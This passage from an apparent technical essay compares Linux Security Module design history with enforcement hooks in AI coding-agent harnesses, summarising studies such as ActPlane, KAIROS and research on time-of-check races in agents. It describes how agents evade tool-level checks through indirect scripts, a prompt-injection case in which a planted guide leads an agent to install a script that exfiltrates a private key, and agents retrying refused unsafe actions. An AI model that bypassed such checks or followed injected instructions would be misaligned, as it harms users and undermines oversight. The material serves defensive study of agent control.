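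The developers also disagreed about what counted as a missing check. One report concerned a second way to read symbolic links on the XFS filesystem. It required a powerful administrator capability but didn't call the LSM hook that the usual route calls. Some developers thought the capability was enough. Others wanted the hook as well, and the PeX team agreed with them because LSM is supposed to restrict even root.

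In another case, PeX found a hook that guarded file reads on some code paths but not others. The developers replied that the hook was only for firmware and kernel modules, so no check was missing. The researchers found no documentation of that limit, and they found the hook used for other kinds of files.

People can't settle whether a hook is missing until someone has written down what it is supposed to protect. The Linux developers hadn't done this for much of LSM, so PeX had to infer it from the code. A harness probably has far fewer routes to each action than the Linux kernel, so its vendor would need much less effort to publish a list of what each hook is supposed to protect.

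### Pathnames, labels and eight new hooks

Sometimes a hook is in a sensible place but the kernel doesn't give the module the information its policy needs. AppArmor had this problem for years because its rules identify files differently from SELinux's.

SELinux labels each file, and its rules refer to those labels. AppArmor's rules refer to files by path, such as `/etc/passwd`. This makes AppArmor easier to administer, but one file can have several paths, so different rules might apply to the same file depending on which path a program uses. At the 2006 kernel summit, SELinux developer Stephen Smalley showed a slide titled "pathname-based mechanism considered harmful" and argued that any such mechanism is inherently nondeterministic.

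*Kernel Summit 2006* (2006), LWN's report of the session, also gives the case for identifying files by path. People and programs find files by their paths. A program that needs account information opens `/etc/passwd`, whichever inode is behind the name, so in some sense the path is the file. Torvalds was among those who took this view. Its supporters also thought that controlling who may create new links to a file would remove the biggest objection.

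In the comments on that report, Crispin Cowan, by then at Novell, argued that labels are ambiguous too, because many files can share one. To grant access to just one of those files, an administrator has to relabel it and then revise every policy that uses the old label. Cowan thought extra names for a file mattered less in AppArmor because its policies list what a program may open and block everything else. A critic replied that the same path can lead to different files for programs with different views of the filesystem.

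Johansen (2007), in *AppArmor FAQ*, argued more modestly that the suitability of pathnames "depends on what you are primarily trying to protect". The kernel's developers never agreed on the principle, but Corbet (2008), in *TOMOYO Linux and pathname-based security*, reported that by April 2008 Torvalds had ruled pathname-based modules acceptable.

After the ruling, AppArmor and TOMOYO, which also used pathnames, still lacked information they needed. The `mkdir` hook, for example, doesn't receive the `vfsmount`, which records where the filesystem is attached to the machine's directory tree. A module could therefore tell that a program was trying to create `reports/june` on some disk, but not whether the full path began with `/home` or `/backup`.

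Takeda (2008), in *Introduce new LSM hooks where vfsmount is available*, lists five earlier attempts to solve this:

1. TOMOYO's developers added their own hooks outside LSM. Reviewers refused, because the purpose of LSM was to have a single set of hooks for every module.
2. The module looked up the missing record through the process making the request. This could make two parts of the kernel wait for each other forever.
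3. The developers passed the record down through the kernel's general filesystem functions. Al Viro, who maintained that code, objected that those functions and the individual filesystems shouldn't have to handle it. Viro suggested moving the existing hooks up a level instead. Smalley opposed that, because modules would then run before the ordinary permission checks.
4. They attached the record to the process temporarily. Reviewers considered this an abuse of the process's data structure.
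5. They attached the path as text. Nobody explicitly rejected this version, but it seemed to be slow.

The sixth attempt left the existing hooks where they were and added eight new ones a level higher, where the kernel still has the mount record. The new hooks cover creating, removing, linking, renaming and truncating files and directories. James Morris saw no technical errors and asked only for a build option to leave the new hooks out. Viro committed Takeda's final version on 31 December 2008, more than a year after the second attempt on the list.

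Under this patch, the kernel calls two LSM hooks when creating a directory, the path hook before the ordinary permission checks and the older hook after them. SELinux kept the order Smalley wanted, while pathname modules got the opposite order and the information they had been missing. This was a reasonable compromise, but the original hooks had suited policies about labels, and supporting policies about names required a second set.

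The list of hooks is still changing. A patch series from syzbot, an automated kernel-testing service, would replace the hook for mounting filesystems with several narrower ones. The existing hook combines distinct operations, such as moving a mount and changing its settings, which policy authors might want to treat differently.

### The documented limits of agent hooks

OpenAI has documented similar gaps in Codex. According to its hooks page on 11 May 2026, when hooks were an experimental feature, the pre-tool hook could intercept only simple shell commands, not file edits, web searches, MCP calls or other tools. Codex would accept a hook pattern for file edits as valid but never run the hook. That is worse than an error message, because a team could believe it had a working check.

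Codex's hooks have changed a good deal since the May list, including in the August 2026 releases, so the list doesn't reliably show which tools they cover now. OpenAI calls the hook only a guardrail partly because a model can produce the same effect as a blocked action indirectly, through a program that an approved command starts. Adding more hook events can't remove that limit. Anthropic warns about rules on Bash commands for the same reason.

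Whether a harness hook is enough depends on the rule. It is enough for a rule about which web pages the agent may fetch with its search tool, but much weaker for a rule that no process may delete a certain folder.

### The rules developers write for agents

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this for coding projects and then built a system to enforce some of the rules in the operating system. On 23 May 2026, they took a snapshot of 64 public GitHub repositories with files named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, in which developers write instructions for agents. They prioritized recent projects about AI agents, and the repositories were popular, with a median of about 20,000 stars.

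A language-model pipeline divided 84 instruction files into 2,116 statements and labelled each by type, topic, how a system could enforce it and what context enforcement would need. A script confirmed that the extracted text matched the files, and Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the work. Human annotators reviewed a sample of 100 statements and found the labels correct.

The researchers counted a statement as a policy if it required, forbade or put conditions on something the agent might do. That gave 1,361 policies, or 64% of the statements. The rest were descriptions, such as which programming language a project uses. They then sorted the policies by the least demanding kind of check that would be enough:

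| What the policy concerns | Example | Share of policies | Can ActPlane enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or communication | Explain your reasoning before making changes | 17% | No |
| The contents of a file | Prefer `const` to `let` in code | 38% | No |
| A single event | Never push directly to the main branch | 29% | Yes |
| Several events | Run the full test suite before committing | 16% | Yes |

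The last three rows add up to the 83% of policies that the researchers call observable at system level. ActPlane's hooks can enforce only the last two rows, which contain 607 policies, or about 45%. The largest group within the 83% concerns the contents of files, and the researchers leave those policies to linters, programs that check the style and structure of code. In one place, the paper mistakenly states that most policies require enforcement by the operating system.

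These figures describe what developers ask of coding agents, much of which is house style. They don't measure what share of dangerous actions a hook in either place would catch. Still, 81% of the repositories had at least one policy that requires tracking several events.

### How ActPlane enforces a rule

ActPlane runs its checks in the Linux kernel, using BPF LSM to block operations and the kernel's tracing points to observe them. Each rule specifies a source, such as any process the agent started, and an operation, such as running `git commit`. It also includes a reason that the model can read, and it may include a condition. For example, one rule in the paper stops the agent from committing unless the project's tests have succeeded since the last change to a source file.

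To apply such a rule, ActPlane tracks what has happened by attaching labels to processes, files and network addresses, and copying the labels as data moves. If a process reads a file of passwords, it acquires that file's label. Any file it then writes gets the label too, and so does any process that reads the new file. A rule can then forbid anything with the label from connecting to an outside address. ActPlane never removes labels from an object in normal use, so a long session can become too restricted. Starting a fresh process clears the labels.

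An ActPlane rule can block an operation before it happens, kill the process afterwards, or let the operation proceed and notify the agent. A Codex agent translated all 607 enforceable policies into ActPlane rules for less than three cents per policy, and every translation compiled. However, 66% of the resulting clauses only notified the agent and would have let the operation proceed.

ActPlane formally guarantees that it checks "every event delivered to a configured hook". This is narrower than complete mediation because coverage depends on which hooks exist and which of them ActPlane uses.

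### ActPlane against checks on tool calls

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 of the rules. For each rule, an agent that knew nothing about the enforcement systems wrote five short work histories, two that followed the rule and three that broke it. The tool call itself broke the rule in one of those three, while in the other two it set off a script or another file that did. They replayed all 190 histories under five systems and let the agent continue for up to five more steps.

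The three rival systems all worked at the tool-call level. One used a language model to judge each call, one matched text patterns, as many harness hooks do, and FIDES tracked data flow between tools. The evaluation also included a version of ActPlane that refused actions without explaining why. A system got credit for a violation only if it detected the problem and the agent then complied. It got credit for permitted work if it let the agent finish.

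| System | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Permitted work handled correctly, of 76 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging tool calls | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

ActPlane did best by a wide margin, and it kept its lead when the researchers repeated the test with a different model. But they were evaluating their own system on a benchmark they had built to include indirect violations. All five systems did about equally well when the violation was in the tool call itself. ActPlane's lead came from the indirect cases, which made up two-thirds of the violations in the benchmark. Nobody knows what the proportion is in ordinary use.

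The version of ActPlane without explanations detected 75% of the violations, nearly as many as the full version and about twice as many as the tool-level systems. Yet it had the worst result on violations, because the agent complied after only 31% of those detections, compared with 98% when it received an explanation. Better coverage alone therefore did little to help the agent recover. This score counts a blocked action as a failure if the agent doesn't recover, so the result may not matter to an operator who only wants to prevent one harmful action.

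Explanations may also disrupt permitted work. Full ActPlane interfered with 18 pieces of permitted work, while the silent version interfered with one. The researchers attribute 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad. But the silent version ran the same kernel engine, so the explanations probably contributed, perhaps by leading the agent to abandon permitted work.

The slowdown was small. With 32 rules loaded, replaying an agent's session took 1.9% longer and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. The overhead stayed below 8.4% with 100 rules. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, which hides most of the delay. The researchers measured this when no rule was firing, so the figures exclude the overhead of handling violations.

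Two further tests of ActPlane used benchmarks built by others. One used 21 coding tasks with enforceable rules, chosen from the 217 in OctoBench. Compared with no enforcement, ActPlane raised the score for carrying out the user's request by 9.9 points and the compliance score by only 2.8.

OpenAgentSafety has 361 office and personal-assistant tasks in which doing as asked would cause harm, such as leaking credentials. A separate agent wrote rules for each task beforehand, based on its description. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the 28 failures were harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane doesn't try to judge. In others, which the researchers call hook-coverage gaps, the damage happened inside a separate service, such as a database, that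 ActPlane's hooks couldn't reach. Moving the checks into the kernel closed some gaps but left others at the boundary with other services.

### What the operating system cannot recognise

The kernel handles an email, a software download and a leaked password in much the same way, as traffic to a network address. It can block the address, but it can't check whether the email is going to the right customer or includes an unfinished draft. A harness can check both if the agent sends the email through a tool call, because the request contains the recipient and the text.

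This problem predates AI agents. Ganapathy and colleagues gave the example of a rule against copying text from a high-security window and pasting it into a low-security one. The operating system has no cut or paste operations, which exist only in the X server, the program that manages the windows. They therefore thought the X server should enforce the rule with its own hooks.

Many of the policies in the ActPlane study pose the same problem. Only 26% of the 1,127 observable policies included all the information a check would need. Another 64% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and the remaining 9% depended on the current task. For example, a check can't enforce a rule against updating dependencies without approval unless it can detect whether the user approved. Tool-level checks are worst at tracking policies that involve several events, and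 95% of those policies needed project or task context, so neither the kernel nor a simple hook can enforce most of them alone.

ActPlane has the kernel enforce rules that an agent writes, since the agent has read the project and the request. An agent can add rules for itself and the processes it starts, but it can't remove or weaken rules loaded before it began. Zheng and colleagues intend those earlier rules to hold even if an attacker takes control of the agent. Rules that the agent writes during its work only help if it is trying to comply, because a hijacked agent could write useless rules or none.

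The old dispute over names also applies here. A rule about `git commit` matches the Git program by name, so it misses other software that does the same job, as the researchers acknowledge. A rule about writing to the project's `.git` directory would catch both Git and the other software, but it would also catch commits that the user wanted.

ActPlane depends on the harness for its explanations too. When the kernel stops an action, ActPlane writes the reason to a file, and an ordinary agent hook passes it to the model.

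## Changes between the check and the action

Even if a hook is in the right place and its module makes the right decision, the action may be wrong by the time it happens. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight.

1. At 10:00 the agent reads a fare of 200 on the airline's website.
2. At 10:01 the harness asks the user to approve the purchase, and the user does.
3. At 10:02 the airline raises the fare to 260.
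4. At 10:03 the agent buys the ticket. The harness has the approval on record and lets the request through, so the user pays 260.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. A program checks something, that thing changes, and the program acts as if the check still held. The change here wasn't malicious, but an attacker who controls the thing being checked could cause the same fault deliberately. An ordinary hook on the purchase might miss the change, because the request may specify only the flight, which is still the one the user approved.

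### Why Linux rejected checks at the system-call boundary

Wright and colleagues rejected checks at the system-call boundary partly because of this race. Both a file's name and the file it refers to can change before the kernel uses them. When a program asks the kernel to open a file, it passes the address in its own memory where the name is stored. A checker at the system-call boundary reads the name from that memory and makes its decision, then the kernel reads the memory again to carry out the request. The program can write to that memory between the two reads, so the checker and the kernel may read different names.

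Checking at the boundary, known as system-call interposition, was popular anyway, especially in antivirus products. *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility* (Watson, 2013) reports that earlier research had demonstrated exploitable races between such wrappers and the kernels beneath them. The article looks back on the MAC Framework, which does for the FreeBSD operating system roughly what LSM does for Linux. Apple considered interposition when it was choosing a basis for sandboxing apps on Macs and iPhones. According to Watson, Apple was convinced by arguments that interposition was fallible and adopted the MAC Framework instead.

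### Checking the kernel's own object

LSM calls its hook only after the kernel has found the file's inode, so the module and the kernel work on the same object. If someone later points the name at another file, the kernel still uses the inode that the module approved. LSM's developers also avoided passing the hooks pointers into the program's memory.

FreeBSD handles a file write similarly. The kernel locks its record of the file, has the security modules check whether the write is allowed, and holds the lock until the write is finished. No other process can change the file's security label in the meantime. The lock is essential because it makes the check and the action a single step for the rest of the system.

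Hooks inside the kernel still leave several problems unsolved. FreeBSD's modules don't receive the data that a program wants to write. The framework's designers left it out because it is still in the program's memory, where it could change after a module inspects it. Such a hook can stop a program from writing to a file, but it can't reliably enforce a rule about what the program writes. Rules about file contents were the largest group in the ActPlane study.

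It may also be unclear whose permission matters. One process can open a file and another can write to it later, after the administrator has changed the rules. FreeBSD passes both identities to the module. A module that checks the opener's identity treats the original permission as lasting, while one that checks the current writer's can apply a revocation. Designers of agent harnesses must similarly decide whether an approval lasts until the user withdraws it or needs confirming at each use.

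Putting a hook next to a kernel object doesn't guarantee that the kernel will then use that same object. The file-locking fault that static analysis found in 2002 was this kind of race. More importantly for agents, the kernel can lock only its own records. The airline fare is on another company's server, so a lock on the user's laptop can't stop the fare from changing.

### Agents leave longer gaps

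An agent has to run a language model between reading something and acting on it, and this often takes several seconds. If the action also needs a person's approval, the gap can last as long as that person is away.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study these races in language-model agents. They took AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and kept the 66 ordinary tasks that need at least two tool calls. They labelled a task vulnerable to a race if one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged. By that definition, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable, but this figure doesn't measure how often something actually changes between the two calls.

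They tried three mitigations, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky sequences of calls reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor compared the agent's calls with a list of risky pairs that GPT-4o had drawn up from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned itself.
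- Fusing two calls into one tool, so that the model doesn't run between them, cut the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap shrank by 95%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. A monitor that catches 14% of vulnerable plans would flag about 12% of runs, so the figure may count only the cases that the monitor detected. The shorter gap is the more convincing result. But fusing works only if ordinary code can make the decision between the two calls. Code can apply a rule like "buy if the fare is at most 200", but "buy if this looks like a good deal" still needs the model.

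Little research followed at first. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, listed only two papers on these races. The other, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open-source browser agents on five real websites and nine purpose-built pages that change while the agent is thinking.

On one page, which closely resembles the fare example, the agent may buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has read it. All ten agents failed this test, every other test in which a price or stock level changed, and both tests in which a code or puzzle expired.

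Seven of the ten also failed when the layout changed. For example, a pop-up would appear over a link and the agent would click the pop-up, because these seven click at a position on the screen. The other three avoided this by selecting a page element by its identity. If the element is gone, their click usually fails instead of landing on something else. But selecting the right button didn't help when the price beside it had changed.

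### Checking closer to the action

The simplest remedy is to check again immediately before acting. Asking the model to do this is unreliable. Jiang and colleagues added a warning about page changes to one agent's instructions, and it made no measurable difference. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave models working in simulated office services a tool for checking whether an approval was still valid. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in only 12, and its unauthorised completions fell from 30 to 22.

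Software can do the check before every action. Jiang and colleagues had the browser record changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model was planning. Just before each action, their validator checked this record and, if anything relevant had changed, cancelled the action and alerted the user. After they added this to one agent that had failed all 14 tests, it had no failures in ten runs of each test. The validator added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

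The validator left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the action, compared with about ten seconds of planning. Jiang and colleagues think that only browser makers can close this remaining gap, for example by letting an agent submit a click with a condition that the browser tests as it carries out the click. The validator may also stop the agent over harmless changes, because many sites constantly refresh advertisements and other widgets.

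Checking shortly before an action is a good defence against accidental changes but a poor one against someone who can control their timing. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested several kinds of check on a PostgreSQL database, using sixteen operations such as restarting a job or deleting a file. When they forced a change into the gap between a check and the write that followed it, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. These included every trial in which the change was harmful, and the rate was the same with no check at all. When other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe if a separate check came before the write, compared with 66% in one busy configuration without a check.

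### Binding an approval to an exact object or version

In the fare example, the user approved a purchase at 200, but the harness recorded the approval without the price. If it had recorded the price, a later check could have compared that price with the new fare.

Two common safeguards are a version check, which allows the action only if the record hasn't changed since the agent read it, and a condition, which allows it as long as certain facts still hold. If the airline had corrected a spelling mistake in the listing and left the fare at 200, a version check would have blocked the purchase, but a condition on the price would have allowed it.

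Zheng, Long and colleagues built both the version check and the condition into the database write, so that nothing could change between the check and the write. Neither allowed an unsafe write in the main tests. But when the change was harmless, the version check refused 80% of the actions, while the condition refused none. Across all the trials, including those where the right answer was to refuse, the version check completed 38% of the actions safely and the condition completed 74%.

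The condition did worse on problems that nobody had written into it. Five further tests used hazards such as an expired approval or a used-up quota, and the condition missed all five. The version check caught three, because those changes touched the same record. A team that knows exactly what makes an action safe should probably write conditions. Otherwise the version check is the safer default, though it refuses more actions.

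It also matters whether the model or the software around it (the harness) keeps track of the version number. When the model had to repeat the number in its request, 4.9% of the replayed decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had read. The small model Phi-4-mini did this in 44% of its requests. When the harness recorded the number, there were no unsafe writes. Models that copied the number faithfully had few problems, and larger models may well have fewer still, but the harness can easily record the number itself.

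An agent may retry an unsafe action after it is refused. The models did so 48% of the time when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate dropped to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and the current value. ActPlane's explanations had a similar effect.

### When the approval itself changes

A version check can't detect that someone has withdrawn an approval, because the withdrawal doesn't change the record the agent is about to update. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes checking the approval and everything it depends on at the moment the action takes effect. The approval must still be valid and must cover this exact request, and the facts behind it must be current. Any earlier steps it depends on must be complete, and the workflow must not have been cancelled.

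All of these must belong to the same approval. Suppose Ann approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone edits the ticket, making it version 8, and Bob approves the change to that version but later withdraws his approval. A checker that tests these separately could find a valid approval (Ann's) and a matching version (Bob's) and let the change through, although no valid approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro built this case to test the design and didn't find it in a real product.

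Real products have had simpler faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, and the product ran something the approval didn't cover. Thirteen of the 17 concern a single product, so they don't show how common such faults are. Still, they suggest that recording exactly what the user approved is worthwhile even where races are rare.

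Current tools vary in what they check. In the versions Santos-Grueiro examined, LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands SDK ran approved calls without rechecking the approval or outside data. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties its decision to a fingerprint of the call's arguments, and Claude Code, according to its documentation, rechecks where a path leads when it opens a file.

Santos-Grueiro also tested how much of this a hook could do. LangChain lets outside code run around each tool call, and the test system used this hook to check the approval before the call. The ticket service then checked it again as part of its own write. In the scripted cases, LangChain alone carried out eight changes without valid approval. With both checks in place, the hook refused six attempts and the service refused three more. In one of those three, the approver withdrew approval after the hook's check, so no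 hook that runs before the call could have caught it.

Sometimes the agent itself causes the change. All five models in the study grouped two edits to the same ticket into one message, and the approver accepted both while the ticket was at version 7. The first edit moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval under the test's policy. In every case, LangChain without the protection carried out the second edit, and the protected version refused it.

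### Delaying effects until validation

Databases often let a program work on provisional changes and check them only at the commit, when they become permanent. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a whole agent. The Kairos system is mainly a defence against prompt injection. It delays a decision until there is more evidence about what an action is for.

Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and puts a monitor at its edge. File operations on the user's project and all network traffic have to pass the monitor, whether they come from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. The monitor first applies a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and who may receive it. It releases an action if the policy supports it and refuses one that a rule forbids. Kairos holds the rest where it can:

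- For a file change, it updates a copy that only the agent can see. The user's own files stay as they were until Kairos commits the change.
- For a network request that would change something, such as posting a message, it keeps the request back and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- For a request that fetches information, it has to decide immediately, because the agent needs the real answer to continue.

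A separate language model or a person later decides whether to release what Kairos has held, based on the user's task and a record of what the agent has done since. In the paper's main example, an online guide leads the agent to install a script that runs at every Git commit. That could be normal project setup, so Kairos holds the change and lets the agent carry on. When the agent commits its work, the script tries to send a private key to an outside address. The policy blocks the transfer, and Kairos then discards the script as well.

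On AgentDojo's prompt-injection tests, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without protection. When Hempel and colleagues turned off holding and had Kairos refuse everything the policy couldn't support, the agent completed only 42.7%, and security didn't measurably improve. In a different benchmark, attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% with no defence.

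These benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so there were no real files or network requests to hold. Instead, an adapter turned each tool call into an event for Kairos to evaluate, so the results test its decisions more than its virtual machine. In separate timing tests, the real system added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. The extra model calls increased token use by 18% on ordinary tasks and 34% under attack.

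Holding actions can also disrupt the agent's work. On more open-ended tasks, the agent with Kairos completed 37% while under attack, compared with 56% for an unprotected agent, because later steps often depended on actions Kairos was still holding. Kairos can discard a file change, but it can't remove the stand-in reply from the model's context, so it has to tell the agent that the action never happened and rely on the agent to adjust.

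Kairos as it stands wouldn't solve the fare problem. Its final decision depends on where a request's values came from and whether the request fits the task, and a purchase based on the old approval could pass both checks. Holding the request gives the fare more time to change. To deal with stale data, a system like this would also have to check the price when it released the purchase.

### What a hook can do alone

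| Remedy | In the fare example | What a hook can do alone | Where it needs help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check closer to the action | Read the fare again just before paying | Repeat the check and refuse the call | Whoever holds the data must join the check to the action to close the last gap |
| Bind the approval | Approve this flight at no more than 200 | Compare the request with a saved approval | The harness must save what the user saw and run exactly what the hook checked |
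| Delay the effects | Hold the payment until a final check | Stop a call, or make it wait for an answer | The runtime must keep a separate copy of files, hold network requests and discard what it refuses |

A hook works best for the first two remedies. It can reread a price or compare a request with an approval, and a team can write one without waiting for the vendor. But it can't control what happens after it returns its answer. If another hook then rewrites the request, the comparison no longer applies to what will run. Delaying effects is mostly work for the core runtime, because an ordinary pre-tool hook can't give the agent a private copy of its files or undo what a running command has done.

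Moving a check into the core doesn't remove the race by itself either. Zheng, Long and colleagues tried to stop a database from deleting a file record that something else still referred to. They put the check inside the delete command itself. When another program was adding a reference at the same moment, the database still deleted the record in all 100 trials. It stopped doing so only when both programs had to take the same lock first.

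### Actions on remote services

The airline would have to provide that lock, or an equivalent, for the fare, since neither a hook nor a kernel on the user's machine can. Kairos can hold a purchase request before it is sent, but can't take it back afterward.

Some services let a client attach conditions to a request. With HTTP's `If-Match` header, for example, a server applies a change only if the record is still at a given version. An airline could similarly accept a maximum price with each order and refuse the order if the fare had risen above it. The harness or a hook could set the limit based on the user's approval, and the airline would enforce it at the time of sale.

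The approval and the fare are still in different systems. The user's employer might run the approval system, and the airline can't see when a manager withdraws consent. Santos-Grueiro tested this arrangement with separate approval and ticket services. `If-Match` missed every withdrawn approval, because the ticket hadn't changed. Checking both services just before the write caught earlier withdrawals but missed any that came after the check.

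The design that caught both used a reservation. The approval service issued a permit for one exact change, valid once and for a limited time, and the ticket service used up the permit as part of the write. This design requires both services to cooperate. It also doesn't let a manager who changes their mind cancel a permit already issued, so a longer permit leaves more time for an unwanted purchase. But a very short one may expire before the agent can use it. With 16 workers sharing one client program, almost none of the permits that lasted a tenth of a second led to a completed change, mostly because of delays in the client.

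## Running several policy modules at once

Most of the examples so far had one policy for each action, but an agent in a workplace may be subject to several. Suppose a company forbids sending customer data outside the company, a project requires tests before every commit, and a security product checks for signs of prompt injection. Different people write these policies and change them without consulting each other, and each expects their own to apply in full.

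Harnesses combine such policies by default. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, hooks in user or project settings add to an administrator's hooks rather than replace them. Codex also loads every matching hook, whichever configuration file it comes from.

Linux administrators wanted the same thing. LWN's examples in 2012 were adding some AppArmor restrictions to a distribution's SELinux policy and running SELinux sandboxes on a TOMOYO system. Containers, which let one machine run software built for another Linux distribution, increased the demand. *Namespacing & Stacking the LSM* (Schaufler and Johansen, 2017) described an Ubuntu container, which expects AppArmor, on a Red Hat machine, which uses SELinux.

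### The first module decides

Wright and colleagues accepted in 2002 that some modules would have to work together, but considered the general problem of combining security policies intractable. Two sensible policies can conflict. If a company requires the agent to save a copy of every message in an archive folder before sending it, and a project forbids writing outside its own folder, the agent can't send any messages. Software can't work out which rule to relax, because that depends on what the people who wrote the rules would accept.

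LSM therefore left the problem to the modules. The kernel had a single table of hook functions, and the first module to register filled it. A second module couldn't replace those entries and had to register with the first module, which could reject it. If the first module accepted it, the first module also controlled when to call the second and how to combine their results.

This kept the framework simple, and it was enough to run SELinux with the capabilities module. But it gave the author of the first module control over all the others, which was one of Ott's complaints about LSM. A company policy loaded second would have applied only where the first module allowed it.

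Modules also had to share the security fields that LSM added to the kernel's records. Each field held one pointer, so two modules that both needed to label files would have needed the same pointer. Wright and colleagues avoided this conflict for the capabilities module by leaving its data where it already was, outside the new field.

In the LWN discussion *Comments on "Stackable security modules"*, jamesm (2004) argued that developers should combine modules at a higher level than LSM, where they could design an interface with stronger semantics. Anyone was free to write a module that combined several security models.

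### From one table to a list for each hook

In February 2011, David Howells proposed building stacking into the framework. Casey Schaufler, the author of Smack, said at the time that he would post his own solution in a "day or two", but it took him more than a year and a half. He was still working on the problem in 2025.

The first large step came in August 2015, when Linux 4.2 replaced the single table with a list of functions for each hook. The kernel still uses these lists. For most hooks, if one module refuses an operation, the kernel stops it without calling the remaining modules. Small modules such as Yama, which restricts programs' ability to debug other programs, could now run beside SELinux or AppArmor without help from either.

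The large modules still couldn't run together, because they all used the same security fields. Adding fields might have slowed the kernel down. The kernel checks permissions for each part of a file's path, so even one extra memory access per check adds up. Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News* describes Torvalds's attempt to remove such an access by moving some of SELinux's data directly into the inode. Schaufler replied that his stacking work would bring the access back. He had assumed that the inode could never hold more than the one pointer, and said that stacking could get "considerably easier" if that was wrong.

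Linux 5.1, released in 2019, kept the single pointer in several kinds of object but divided the memory it points to among the modules. Each module declares at startup how much space it needs. The framework adds up these requests, allocates one block for each object, and tells each module where its part begins.

The same release added explicit ordering of modules through `CONFIG_LSM` and the boot option `lsm=`, though administrators don't control every position. Wallace (2026) explains in a proposed correction to the kernel's documentation that the integrity modules always come last, and that the lockdown module comes before even capabilities if the kernel's builder chose to start it early.

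### Interfaces built for one module

Sharing memory inside the kernel didn't help programs outside it that expected a single module. A program can read its own security label from `/proc/self/attr/current`, which returns only one label. With two modules running, a program that expects an SELinux label might get the name of an AppArmor profile.

Running AppArmor and SELinux together could stop a machine from starting. In February 2021, Topi Miettinen tested version 24 of Schaufler's patches for running AppArmor with any other module. The boot failed when AppArmor came before SELinux in the boot list and SELinux was enforcing its policy. The errors came from systemd, the program that starts the rest of the system, which couldn't determine its own SELinux label.

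Version 26 followed that May, with 25 patches. By August 2022 Schaufler hoped to get version 38 or 39 into Linux 6.1, but Paul Moore, the LSM maintainer, wanted new system calls first. Linux 6.8 added three in March 2024. One lists the active modules, another gives a program its security attributes with a labelled entry for each module, and the third lets a program set an attribute for a module it names. Older programs don't benefit until they switch to these calls.

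### Resources that modules can't share

Linux can attach a 32-bit number called a secmark to a network packet, and a module can use this number to decide which programs may receive the packet. SELinux, Smack and AppArmor can all use secmarks, but each packet has only one.

In June 2025 Schaufler proposed removing the last rules that keep the large modules apart. His 15 patches, *No exclusive LSMs*, would let audit records include labels from several modules and let several modules have their own mount options. Secmarks and a few other mechanisms would each be available to only one module. Schaufler tested SELinux, Smack and AppArmor on Fedora, and AppArmor with Smack on Ubuntu. Using SELinux and Smack on Fedora also required a change to systemd.

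In October 2025, Moore objected to a version of the secmark patch that would disable SELinux's secmark support when another module had the secmark. The patch did this through a function that existed only to save time for people who don't use packet rules. An administrator could then label packets for SELinux and find that the kernel wasn't enforcing the policy. Schaufler replied that this administrator had arguably configured the system wrongly. The rule was "first LSM gets it", so anyone who wanted SELinux to use secmarks had to list SELinux first. He admitted that complex combinations were hard to get right and would probably confuse some administrators.

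Schaufler is right that when two modules need the same number, only one can have it. But Moore's worry matters more for safety checks, because a module that starts and silently skips some of its rules doesn't alert the administrator to the problem, whereas one that refuses to start does.

The standard Linux kernel apparently still can't run SELinux, AppArmor and Smack together. If the boot list names two of the three, the kernel starts the first and skips the second. *The State and Direction of LSM Stacking* (Schaufler, 2025) called support for arbitrary combinations "an ongoing activity". As of May 2026, AppArmor's guide still described major modules as mutually exclusive, and said that some work on combining them exists but isn't widely used on general-purpose systems.

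Most of this delay came from data and interfaces that the modules had to share. Little of it came from disagreement about how to combine verdicts, because since 2015 the kernel has allowed an operation only if every module approves it. Agent hooks also share the request itself, which several of them may try to change.

### How Claude Code and Codex combine verdicts

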